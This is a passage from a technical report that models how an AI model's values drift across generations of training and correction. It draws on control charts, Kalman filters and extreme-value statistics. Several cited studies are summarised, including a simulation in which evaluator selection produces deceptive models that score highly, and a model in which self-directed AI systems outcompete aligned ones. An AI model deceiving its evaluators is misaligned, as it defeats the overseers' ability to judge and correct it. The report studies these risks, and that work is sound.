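An error can also last for a few generations, which falls between independent errors and a permanent bias. A developer might keep a flawed grader for several handoffs, then replace it with one that has a different flaw. Let the correlation between errors be rho at successive handoffs, rho² two handoffs apart, and so on. If the grader causes the whole error and the developer has a 20% chance of replacing the grader at each handoff, rho is 0.8.

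The earlier derivation simply added the variance of the new error to what survived of the old variance. That no longer works, because the deviation a model inherits contains remnants of earlier errors, and the new error tends to point the same way as they did. The latest of those errors adds rho sigma² to the covariance between x(t) and e(t), the one before it adds a rho² sigma², the next a² rho³ sigma², and so on. Together they come to rho sigma² / (1 − a rho). The variance recursion gains twice a times this amount:

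V = a² V + sigma² + 2 a rho sigma² / (1 − a rho)

Solving for V gives

V = [sigma² / (1 − a²)] × (1 + a rho) / (1 − a rho)

The first factor is the old stationary variance, and the second is the effect of repetition. For a gain of 0.9 and rho of 0.8, the second factor is 1.72 / 0.28, or about 6.1, so the spread is about 2.5 times as wide. With noise of 3 requests, the spread grows from 6.9 requests to 17.

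| Gain | Spread ÷ noise, rho = 0 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.8 | rho = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.55 | 3.56 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 3.73 | 5.69 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 100 |

As rho approaches 1, the formula becomes V = sigma² / (1 − a)², and the spread becomes sigma / (1 − a). This is the offset formula with sigma in place of b, because errors with a correlation of 1 never change. Each chain draws one error at the start and repeats it forever, which is the same as having a bias of random size. The thousand imaginary developers would have different biases, and the spread in the last column is the spread of their offsets. Someone with a single chain could not tell this from a bias that all developers share.

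When correction is weak, errors with a correlation below 1 are less serious than an error that never goes away. With rho at 0.8, the spread is at most three times the spread from independent errors, however close the gain comes to 1. It therefore grows only as 1/sqrt(k), whereas a permanent error grows as 1/k. This gives developers a reason to replace graders and data sources, even with ones that are no better. If they replace the flawed component at half of all handoffs instead of a fifth, rho falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the spread at a gain of 0.9 falls by a third. Replacement helps only if the new component has a different flaw, and the shared errors among AI models suggest that it often won't.

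### When the anchor moves

The developers may also change what they want. Suppose they want one fewer refusal with each generation: 40 for the first model, 39 for the next, then 38. Each handoff corrects towards the current target, but the target then moves, which in effect adds +1 to each new model's deviation. With a gain of 0.8, the models end up 1 / 0.2 = 5 requests more cautious than the developers currently want. A steadily moving target therefore produces the same kind of offset as a biased handoff, even if the handoff has no bias.

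If the anchor instead moves randomly, in independent steps of typical size d, it adds d² to the variance of the noise, which widens the band. The effect of a single sudden change fades at the same rate as an initial fault.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) finds the same lag in a model of a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and the user's current values. This fraction, the learning rate, corresponds to k. When the user's values change at a steady speed, the estimate lags behind them by that speed divided by the learning rate. With the simulations' default settings, a speed of 0.002 per step and a learning rate of 0.1, the lag is 0.02.

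The model also lets the assistant influence the user. The user tries to adapt to changing circumstances, but the assistant pulls the user back towards its outdated estimate. At the default pull strength of 0.1, the equations give a lag of 0.08 for the user and 0.10 for the assistant, measured from the values that would suit the circumstances. Raising the pull to 0.4 increases the lags to 0.20 and 0.22, but the gap between user and assistant stays at 0.02.

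The same could happen to developers who use their own current judgement as the anchor while working with the models every day. Comparing a new model with that judgement would show a small, steady deviation even while the models were changing the judgement. A written statement of the intended values, or judgements from people who hadn't used the models, would not change for that reason.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes. Recovery took much longer when the assistant's pull was strong and its learning rate was below 0.1, and faster learning removed much of the delay. These results all come from equations and simulations rather than observations of users, and they assume that the circumstances define a best set of values for people to hold.

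### Are the errors of AI models systematic?

The table of offsets makes a good deal depend on whether b is zero. The nearest thing to a direct measurement of systematic error comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

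error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs.

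The more reasoning or actions a task took, the larger the share of the error that came from variance. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share from variance stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

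These results are less reassuring for a chain than they seem. Random errors do build up much less than a constant push, but a successor learns from a large number of its predecessor's outputs, and random variation largely cancels across them. Hägele and colleagues demonstrated this cancelling by drawing 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. If variance made up 90% of the error in a single answer, averaging 100 independent answers would leave bias responsible for about 92% of the remaining error. To the extent that training averages over examples, successors inherit mainly the bias, even if it looked minor in any one answer.

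RobertM made a related objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that a high share of variance doesn't show whether the bias is small enough to be harmless, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also read most of the experiments as showing that consistency stayed level or improved as models grew. A reply from the paper's side on the same page accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

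The finding about longer reasoning may also have another explanation. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as the cause by comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still less consistent. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. That would be a property of the questions rather than of the model answering them.

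The study's bias is also closer to x than to b. It is the steady departure of one finished model, whereas b is the part of the new error that recurs whenever someone trains a successor. The study usefully divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. The second part resembles the evaluator's error m. Hägele and colleagues believed it was negligible in their tasks but worried it would come to dominate where objectives are poorly specified and models become very capable. This is likely to happen with values, since they have no answer key. On open-ended safety questions, the researchers could measure only the variance. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about being disconnected in nearly every sample.

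Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether failures repeat between models. They gave two AI agents retail and financial tasks in which the first agent passed its work to the second, and ordinary code scored the results. They also call this a handoff, but neither agent trains the other. When both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of 6,000 missions and the second on 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90%) of those.

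Some of that overlap could come from the first agent handing over bad work. But in another set-up, where the agents couldn't see each other's output, two copies of the model still failed together on about 83% of the missions where either failed. Shared weights don't explain all of the overlap either. When the second agent in the original set-up ran a model from Google instead, the figure was still 79%, which suggests that many of the missions were hard for both models. Replacing the model did weaken the association in all three set-ups. Whether the replacement came from the same company or a different one made no consistent difference, though the experiment tried only one of each.

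In the formula, rho is the correlation between the new errors that successive handoffs add. The correlation of 0.92 between the failures of the two Mistral copies was measured across missions, between two copies of a finished model, so it shouldn't be used as rho. At a gain of 0.9, doing so would multiply the variance by more than ten. Neither this test nor the bias–variance study trained one model with the help of another, so neither measured successive generations.

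## How much correction is enough, and how much noise is too much?

Suppose the developers in the refusal example will accept any model that declines between 30 and 50 of the 100 borderline requests. With a gain of 0.8, noise of 3 requests and no bias, the long-run spread is 5 requests. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about one generation in 22 will fall outside the accepted range. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the developers must correct more or make smaller errors. The formula for the spread shows how much extra correction would make up for a given amount of noise.

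### The tolerance rule

The largest acceptable deviation is the *tolerance*, L, which is 10 requests here, and a departure beyond it is an *excursion*. The developers also have to choose what chance of an excursion they will accept in any one generation. That choice fixes z, the number of standard deviations that must fit between the anchor and the tolerance. On a bell curve, z is 1.96 for a chance of 1 in 20, 3.29 for 1 in 1,000 and 4.89 for 1 in a million, counting excursions in both directions. The requirement is z s ≤ L, and substituting s = sigma / sqrt(1 − a²) turns it into a limit on the noise:

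sigma ≤ L sqrt(1 − a²) / z

In the example, the limit is 10 × 0.6 / 3.29, or about 1.8 requests, so noise of 3 requests is far too much. The table gives the limit for a tolerance of 1.

| Gain | Noise limit, 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.263 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 | 0.306 | 0.182 | 0.123 |
| 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.132 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| 0.999 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

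Moving from the first column to the last makes excursions fifty thousand times rarer and requires 60% less noise. If the gain rises from 0.9 to 0.99, noise must fall by 68% just to keep excursions as rare as they were.

Making large deviations rare takes this little extra noise reduction only because the tails of a bell curve are so thin. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the chance of exceeding z standard deviations is at most 1/z². Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 then requires a z of 31.6, which makes the noise limits almost ten times stricter. The true limits probably lie between these two, depending on the gain. When correction is weak, many old errors add up, so the total is close to a bell curve even if the individual errors don't follow one. When correction is strong, the total is mostly the newest error,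 so one badly botched training run shows up at full size.

The rule also works the other way round, as a minimum correction strength for a given amount of noise:

k ≥ 1 − sqrt(1 − (z sigma / L)²)

If the noise is one tenth of L/z, the developers need to remove only 0.5% of the deviation at each handoff. They must remove 13% if it is half of L/z, and 56% if it is nine tenths. No amount of correction is enough if the noise exceeds L/z, because the newest error alone breaks the requirement. In the refusal example L/z is 3.04 requests, so noise of 3 requests is barely tolerable in principle, and the developers would have to remove 84% of the deviation at each handoff.

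These limits are based on the long-run spread, so they are stricter than necessary for short chains with weak correction. With a gain of 0.999, a chain that starts on the anchor has a spread of only 3.15 times the noise after ten handoffs. The tenth model would meet the 1 in 1,000 standard with noise of up to 0.096, about seven times the limit in the table. However, the standard applies to a single generation, and the chance of at least one excursion grows with the number of generations. The next section calculates that chance.

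Having several dimensions also tightens the limits, but only modestly. For 100 independent dimensions to have an overall chance of 1 in 1,000 that any falls outside its tolerance, the chance for each must be about 1 in 100,000. Again assuming a bell curve, that raises z to 4.42 and lowers every noise limit by a quarter.

### When bias uses up half the tolerance

A constant bias moves the centre of the band to b / (1 − a), so less room remains on one side. A safe rule is

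|b| / (1 − a) + z s ≤ L

If each handoff adds a bias of one extra refusal and the gain is still 0.8, the offset is 5 requests, half the tolerance. The remaining 5 requests must cover 3.29 standard deviations, so the spread can be at most 1.5 requests and the noise at most 0.9, half the limit without bias.

The rule is sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. Its z value of 3.29 allows for excursions on both sides, but with an offset of +5 almost none occur on the far side, where the limit is nearly ten standard deviations away. The true chance of an excursion is therefore 1 in 2,000. Allowing the full 1 in 1,000 on the near side would lower z to 3.09 and raise the noise limit by 6%.

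Bias can also make the requirement impossible to meet. With a gain of 0.9, the same extra refusal produces an offset of 10 requests, the whole tolerance, so half of all models would exceed it however small the noise. The bias has to stay below k L for any noise level to be acceptable. With a gain of 0.99, that means less than a tenth of a request per handoff.

### Why full correction can be too much

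So far we have assumed that developers know what the deviation is, in which case stronger correction always helps until it removes the whole deviation. In practice, they estimate the deviation from a test, and the correction adds any error in the test to the next model.

Split the noise into two parts. Let q be the typical size of the random error that training adds, and let r now stand for the typical size of the random error in the measurement. The developers measure the current model and remove a share k of the deviation they see:

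x(t+1) = x(t) − k (x(t) + measurement error) + training error

The model keeps (1 − k) x(t) and acquires k times the measurement error. The total noise variance is sigma² = q² + k² r², and the stationary variance becomes

V = (q² + k² r²) / (1 − (1 − k)²) = (q² + k² r²) / (k (2 − k))

The correction strength now appears in the numerator as well. With q = 1, the spread comes out as follows.

| Correction strength | Spread, perfect measurement (r = 0) | r = 1 | r = 3 |
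|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.24 |
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 2.31 | 2.40 |
| 0.28 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 1.31 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

When the measurement error is three times the training error, correcting all of the measured error in each generation is almost as bad as correcting only 5% of it. The best amount to correct is about 28%.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to teach managers that correcting random scatter can increase it. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark on a table, and they land scattered around it. *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces fifteen drops from one of Deming's books under four rules. When nobody touches the funnel, the typical miss (the root mean square) is 2.8 units. When someone moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss, which Deming called tampering, the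 typical miss rises to 4.5. The funnel was already on target, so moving it added the last drop's scatter to the next one's.

Deming's other two rules also have counterparts among handoffs. Under one, the operator aims the funnel at wherever the last marble landed, which produces a random walk, like training each model to match its predecessor. Under the other, the operator measures how far the last marble landed from the mark and sets the funnel the same distance on the opposite side of the mark, ignoring the funnel's previous position. This rule has a gain of −1, and in Deming's fifteen drops the marbles landed as far out as 16 units, compared with 5 when the funnel was left alone.

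Leaving a process alone is right only if it doesn't drift. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied to Deming that processes without drift are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. A chain of AI models is more like those industries, because later models inherit each training error. Deming's funnel experiment is still a good reason not to retrain a model to offset every change in a noisy test score.

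### The same problem in a Kalman filter

Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the best correction strength as the positive solution of

k² + w k − w = 0, which is k = (−w + sqrt(w² + 4w)) / 2

where w = q² / r². For q = 1 and r = 3, w is 1/9 and k is 0.282. At this strength V simplifies to q² / k, or 3.54, and the spread is its square root, 1.88.

Engineers know this equation from the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy readings. After each reading, the filter moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards that reading. K is called the Kalman gain, but it corresponds to the correction strength k in this report, not the gain a. For a quantity that follows a random walk, K settles at the solution of the equation above, where w is the variance of the walk's steps divided by the variance of the reading errors. *Exponentially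 weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) derives this result.

The two problems match because the filter's estimation error follows the same rule as a model's deviation from the anchor. At each step, a share 1 − K of the old error remains, K times the reading error is added, and the quantity itself takes another random step. The estimator moves the estimate towards the quantity, while a developer moves the model towards the anchor. In *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), the settled filter has a memory of −1 / ln(1 − K) readings, which equals the relaxation time. For K = 0.28, that is about three readings, which correspond to three handoffs.

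The filter also shows how much to correct at the start of a chain. If the developers know nothing about the first model's deviation, the first measurement is all they have, so K is 1. With w = 1/9, K then falls to 0.53, 0.39 and 0.33, and settles at 0.28. A developer should therefore correct a larger share of the measured deviation after the first test of a new process than after later ones. If the errors follow bell curves and q and r are known, using older measurements again gains nothing further. Each correction has already used the earlier evidence, so the best guess before the next test is that the deviation is zero.

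That last condition is hard to meet, because developers would have to know the sizes of both errors to pick the best k, and a single series of test scores mixes the two. Fortunately, the spread changes little near its minimum. With r = 3, any k between 0.2 and 0.4 keeps the spread below 2.

### Comparing the levers

A developer with q = 1, r = 3 and the best correction strength can try to narrow the band by correcting more, measuring better, training more precisely or handing over less often.

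| Change | Correction strength | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.88 |
| Double the correction | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Halve the measurement error | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| Halve the training error | 0.15 | 1.28 |

Without a bias in training, stronger correction reduces the spread only up to a strength of 0.28. For example, raising the strength from 0.05 to 0.1 would cut the spread from 3.24 to 2.40. If training also adds a constant bias of 0.5, the strength that minimises the average squared deviation rises to about 0.45, because stronger correction also reduces the offset caused by the bias.

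The last two rows give the spread after the developers readjust the correction to suit the smaller error. If they halve the training error but keep correcting at 0.28, the spread is 1.41 instead of 1.28. When the measurement error is much larger than the training error, the spread is roughly the square root of qr, so halving either error has nearly the same effect, and the better choice is whichever costs less to halve.

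Developers can measure a model's behavior more precisely by testing it on more requests. Suppose they draw 100 requests at random for each test, and the model would decline 40% of all such requests. The measured rate would then have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points from chance alone, and halving that would take 400 requests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of checking as a cause of drift. In its economic model, alignment decays where checking costs more than people think it is worth, and where no amount of spending would help because feedback comes too late or the work is too complex to judge. Firms can spend less by having AI systems verify other AI systems, but in the economic model this speeds up the drift.

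AI verification might still reduce r, since it allows thousands of extra tests, but it can't remove an error that the verifiers share. Such an error is part of the evaluator's fixed error m from the previous section. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that an evaluator's blind spots may worsen if developers revise the evaluator using outputs it selected earlier. In that case, m grows over the generations.

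Some simulation results suggest that the quality of the tests matters more than their number. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) follows populations of models that pass on their traits with mutations while evaluators select among them. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had little of the intended values. Only the combination of better evaluators and tests that adapted over time significantly improved all three measures: fitness, the share of deceptive beliefs and the strength of true values. The simulated models are abstract carriers of traits, so the results support the direction of the argument but don't provide a value for r.

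Reducing the number of handoffs helps most where correction is weakest. Cutting fifty handoffs to ten reduces the spread of a random walk by 55%, but it hardly changes the spread when the gain is 0.8. Even for a random walk, the benefit disappears if the ten handoffs are larger steps and the variance of each step grows in proportion to its size, because ten large steps then add as much variance as fifty small ones.

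The number of generations matters more when the pressure pushes values in one direction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which alignment puts AI systems at a disadvantage in normal times and gives them no compensating advantage in crises. On average, aligned systems then become less common relative to self-directed ones, and this happens faster when more AI generations pass within one human generation. People can later reverse the pressure by favouring aligned systems more accurately, but the recovery starts from whatever share those systems have fallen to.

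### What digital copying can preserve

All of this assumes that every handoff adds some noise. But computers routinely copy files without any, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) uses that fact to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it feasible to preserve detailed values for millions of years or longer.

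The simplest way to correct errors is redundancy. If each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of random damage, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about three times in a million, and among five copies about once in a hundred million. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. For calculations, a computer can run each part several times on different hardware and pass on the most common result. Forethought points out that the chance of error falls exponentially as the hardware grows linearly, so this remains practical even for enormous computations.

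This works under two conditions. The errors must be reasonably independent, so the copies have to be in different buildings in case one burns down. The stored values must also be discrete. A slightly weak signal still counts as a 1, and the circuit restores it to a full 1, so small errors vanish instead of shrinking by some percentage. This is better than any correction in the table because it removes the whole error without adding a new one.

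A copied model therefore has exactly its predecessor's values, faults included. In the handoff equation, this is a gain of 1 with zero noise. A newly trained successor has different weights, often in a different architecture, so there are no corresponding bits to compare or correct by majority vote. Values also don't come in discrete steps to which someone could restore them, so a model that declines 41 requests can't be treated as a damaged copy of one that declines 40.

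Forethought acknowledges a version of this gap even for a single system that keeps running. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a system that learns may change its goals even when it processes everything correctly. Forethought suggests institutional remedies. An organisation could frequently reset its systems to a well-tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, take majority votes among systems with slightly different histories, and have trusted systems test their proposed replacements.

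The last remedy does apply to a trained successor, and exact storage helps somewhat. A preserved early model, started afresh for each evaluation, provides a standard that doesn't drift from one handoff to the next. It can keep the gain below 1 for as long as people use it. The chain then settles around that model's own fault, as it would with any false anchor. The old model must also judge successors more capable than itself, in a world it has to learn about first, and Forethought concedes that it can be hard to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. An organisation that wanted certainty could stop improving its AI systems, but this is of little use to companies whose business is building better ones.

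Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a determined institution could practically eliminate internal drift, though it admits that its arguments don't rule out every source of drift. The claim is about what an institution with great resources and no serious rivals could do, so it is weak evidence about the noise in today's training runs.

The same work also suggests that people might choose one imperfect handover to an AI system that would never need another, rather than many generations of imperfect transfer between humans. In the handoff model, if ordinary handoffs have a gain of 0.9, their spread never exceeds 2.29 times their noise, so the single handover is better only if its typical error is smaller than that. If ordinary handoffs correct nothing, the single handover is eventually better, however inaccurate it is.

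### Who sets the tolerance?

None of the formulas supplies L. It depends on how much harm a deviation does, and people disagree about that.

A hard limit treats every model inside the tolerance as equally good and every model outside it as a failure. Factories worked this way for a long time, accepting any part within its specification limits. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi proposed that loss grows with the square of the distance from the target, even inside the limits. *Taguchi Analysis* gives the reason in terms of a series expansion. Loss is lowest at the target, so its slope there is zero and the first term that matters is the squared one. The average squared loss is again a variance plus a squared bias, as Pattipati (2018), in *ECE6161 Robust Design for Quality*, sets out. For a chain of models the average squared deviation is

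sigma² / (1 − a²) + b² / (1 − a)²

The two standards can rank the same processes in opposite orders. Suppose one developer's process has no offset and a spread of 3.04 requests, and another's has an offset of 5 and a spread of 1.52. With a tolerance of 10, the first goes beyond the limit once in 1,000 generations and the second once in 2,000, so the second does better under a hard limit. But its average squared deviation is 27, against 9 for the first. The first process is much better if a few needless refusals each do a little harm to millions of users, while the second is better if only a model beyond the limit could do serious damage.

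Both curves could be wrong. In the model by Google DeepMind's Tomašev and colleagues, benefits at first fall with the squared distance between a person's values and those that suit the circumstances, then level off, so someone whose values are already far off loses little by moving further away. Harm from an AI system could instead jump once the system begins to resist correction. The harm may also depend on the direction of the error. Forethought gives the example of a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, which could acceptably misjudge edge cases as long as it stopped every flagrant use and rarely interfered with normal activity. Developers of such a system would want to tolerate much less error in one direction than in the other.

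The people who build a system currently usually choose its limits as well. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a framework for keeping AI systems aligned while they improve themselves. Its designers calibrated the framework's drift index on 54 observations, then ran the framework on 189 tasks for up to 20 improvement cycles each. They counted 170 constraint violations on 63 truthfulness tasks and none in coding or mathematics. Because compliance never fell below the acceptable level, they concluded that the framework had prevented any catastrophic failure. Someone with a stricter view of truthfulness could call the same run a failure because of those 170 violations.

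*Taguchi Analysis* mentions that outsiders can be brought in by setting the scale of the loss at the point where half of the customers would complain. That works for faults that customers notice, but Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the worst flaws may be invisible to the people living with them. They imagine a rich, free and peaceful future that still loses most of its potential value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating vast numbers of digital beings. They treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, so a low score on any one of them makes the whole value low. With 20 factors, each at 95% of its best level, the future would reach only 36% of its potential. Reaching half would take 97% on every factor.

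They study civilisation as a whole, and a single model's departures may never have effects on that scale. They also found that a wide range of futures is acceptable under some moral views, though not under most of those they examined. Someone with an undemanding view could accept an L several times larger than someone with a demanding one could, and the noise limit would rise in proportion.

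## How rare are large excursions?

Suppose the developers in the refusal example make their training more precise. They still accept deviations of up to 10 requests, but the noise is now 1.09 requests and the gain is 0.9. The long-run spread is therefore 2.5 requests, and the tolerance extends four spreads in each direction. If deviations follow a bell curve, about one generation in 15,800 falls outside the tolerance.

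Whether that is rare enough depends on what worries the developers. Before releasing a particular model, they want the chance that this model is outside. When planning the next fifty models, they want the chance that any of them is. If a single bad model could do permanent damage, they want to know how many handoffs are likely to pass before the first excursion. The first probability isn't enough to calculate the other two quantities, because a successor inherits most of its predecessor's deviation and excursions therefore cluster. It would be enough if the generations were independent.

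### A small change in the gain

For a single generation, the chance of an excursion is p = 2 Φ(−L/s), where Φ(−z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations below its centre. When the tolerance is several spreads wide, this is close to

p ≈ sqrt(2/π) × (s/L) × exp(−L² / 2s²)

The exponential makes p extremely sensitive to the spread. Substituting s² = sigma² / (1 − a²) turns the exponent into −L² (1 − a²) / (2 sigma²). With the noise fixed at 1.09 requests and the tolerance at 10, as in the table, raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts 1 − a² from 0.19 to 0.0975 and changes the exponent from −8 to −4.1. The spread grows by only 40%, but an excursion becomes about 66 times more likely.

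| Gain | Spread (requests) | Tolerance ÷ spread | One generation outside | Upper bound for 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 1 in 27 million | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1 in 15,800 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1 in 240 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1 in 5 | none below 100% |

The last column is N p, the number of generations times the chance of a large excursion in each. This is an upper bound on the chance of at least one large excursion, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The bound holds however strongly the generations depend on one another, but it is often much too high. A chain that starts on the anchor has a narrower spread in its early generations. At a gain of 0.95, adding up the actual chances for the first fifty generations lowers the bound from 21% to 12%.

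For large N, the bound exceeds 100% and stops being useful. If the deviations follow a bell curve centred on the anchor, a better upper limit is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the exact probability if the generations are independent, and dependence between them can only lower that probability.

### Why excursions come in clusters

In a chain with a gain of 0.9, the successor to a model just outside the tolerance, at 10.5 requests, inherits 9.45 requests, so a new error of only 0.55 would put it outside as well. Averaged over all excursions, the chance that the next generation is also outside is about one in three, compared with 1 in 15,800 for a generation chosen at random. If the tolerance is again four spreads, the chance is 76% at a gain of 0.99 and 1.5% at a gain of 0.5.

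With clustering, the long-run share of generations that lie outside is still p, but the excursions come in fewer groups, so both the quiet periods and the bad periods last longer. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (Auld and Papastathopoulos, 2019) gives the example of daily temperatures, where a cluster of extremes may be a heatwave.

Statisticians measure the effect with the *extremal index*, θ, a number between 0 and 1. Ross Leadbetter made the idea precise, and his 1983 book with Georg Lindgren and Holger Rootzén established it as the standard measure of clustering. Suppose N grows while the tolerance widens, so that N p approaches a fixed number. For most sequences of practical interest, the chance of no excursion among N generations then approaches exp(−θ N p), compared with exp(−N p) if the generations were independent. The average cluster contains 1/θ excursions.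 Under suitable conditions, clusters occur at random and independently of one another, each with a random number of excursions. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) explains this pattern, which statisticians call a compound Poisson process.

In the handoff model, excursions occur singly (θ = 1) in the limit of very wide tolerances, for any constant gain below 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) cites a theorem from the 1983 book that θ is 1 for any stationary sequence with bell-curve deviations if the covariance between generations h steps apart falls faster than 1/log h. In a chain with constant gain a, the covariance falls as a^h, which is much faster.

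When correction is weak, excursions become isolated only if the tolerance is very wide. A model z spreads from the anchor loses (1 − a)z of them at the next handoff, while the new error has a typical size of sqrt(1 − a²) spreads. Excursions are isolated only when the loss is much larger than the error. At a gain of 0.99 and a tolerance of 28 spreads, a model right at the edge of the tolerance still has a 2% chance of a successor outside it. No developer will ever see an excursion of that size if the bell curve holds, so in practice excursions at that gain always come in clusters.

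### Borrowing from the factory floor

Engineers worked out the average wait for a first excursion while studying false alarms in factories. They used the exponentially weighted moving average chart, where each plotted value is r times the latest measurement plus (1 − r) times the previous plotted value. A value outside the chart's limits triggers an alarm. While the factory is running normally, every alarm is false, and the plotted values form a chain with a gain of 1 − r. The average number of points until the first alarm is therefore T, the average number of handoffs until the first excursion.

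Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated T by treating the chart as a Markov chain, a process whose next position depends only on its present one. Let T(x) be the average wait from a deviation of x. One handoff always passes. If the successor lands inside the tolerance at y, the average remaining wait is T(y), so

T(x) = 1 + ∫ T(y) f(y − a x) dy

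where the integral runs from −L to L and f is the bell curve of the new errors. Dividing the range between the limits into narrow cells turns this into a set of linear equations that a computer solves at once.

The documentation of SAS, a statistics program, tabulates the solutions. A share p of all generations lies outside, and a new cluster begins about once every T handoffs, so each cluster contains about T × p excursions. The last three columns below come from this calculation.

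| Gain | Handoffs to first excursion, tolerance of 3 spreads | Excursions per cluster, 2 spreads | 2.5 spreads | 3 spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 397 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 503 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 842 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 1,384 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

In every row of the second column, one generation in 370 is outside the tolerance in the long run. But the wait for an excursion is almost four times as long at a gain of 0.95 as in a chain with full correction, because generations outside the tolerance come in clusters of nearly four. The table sets the tolerance as a multiple of the spread, so the chains with higher gains must have less noise. The clusters shrink as the tolerance widens, as the theorem requires, but they shrink slowly.

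An average wait of 1,384 handoffs doesn't make the first 1,384 safe. Lucas and Saccucci found that, except for short waits, the distribution is nearly geometric, which is the pattern of a constant risk at each step. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) describes the reason. Among chains that have not yet had an excursion, the distribution of deviations settles down, and from then on the same fraction of them leaves at every step. The chance of at least one excursion in N handoffs is therefore about

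1 − exp(−N/T)

Half of all chains have their first excursion before 69% of the average wait has passed, and a tenth have it before 11% has.

The starting point has little effect when excursions are rare. Lucas and Saccucci compared charts that started on target with charts that had been running for a long time. The average waits for an excursion differed by about 10% when they were near 100 steps and by less than 2% when they were near 5,000.

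### The exponential wait

The SAS table stops at 3.5 spreads, but the continuous version of the model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, has a formula for any tolerance. Grebenkov (2014), in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*, reviews the problem for a particle that a spring pulls back towards the centre while molecules knock it about. The average time until it first leaves the range from −L to L is, to leading order,

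T ≈ sqrt(π/2) × (s/L) × exp(L² / 2s²) relaxation times

This gives a wait of about 38 relaxation times for a tolerance of 3 spreads, 930 for 4 and 67,000 for 5. Widening the tolerance from 4 spreads to 5 makes the wait 72 times as long.

In the handoff model, the exponential factor comes from the likeliest series of errors that takes a chain to the limit. To get there, the errors must outweigh the correction. With bell-curve errors, the probability of a particular series falls off as exp(−S / 2 sigma²), where S is the sum of the squared errors, so the likeliest series is the one with the smallest S. Its last error is (1 − a²) L, and each earlier error is a times the one after it. This makes S equal to (1 − a²) L², and dividing by 2 sigma² gives L² / 2s², the exponent in the formula.

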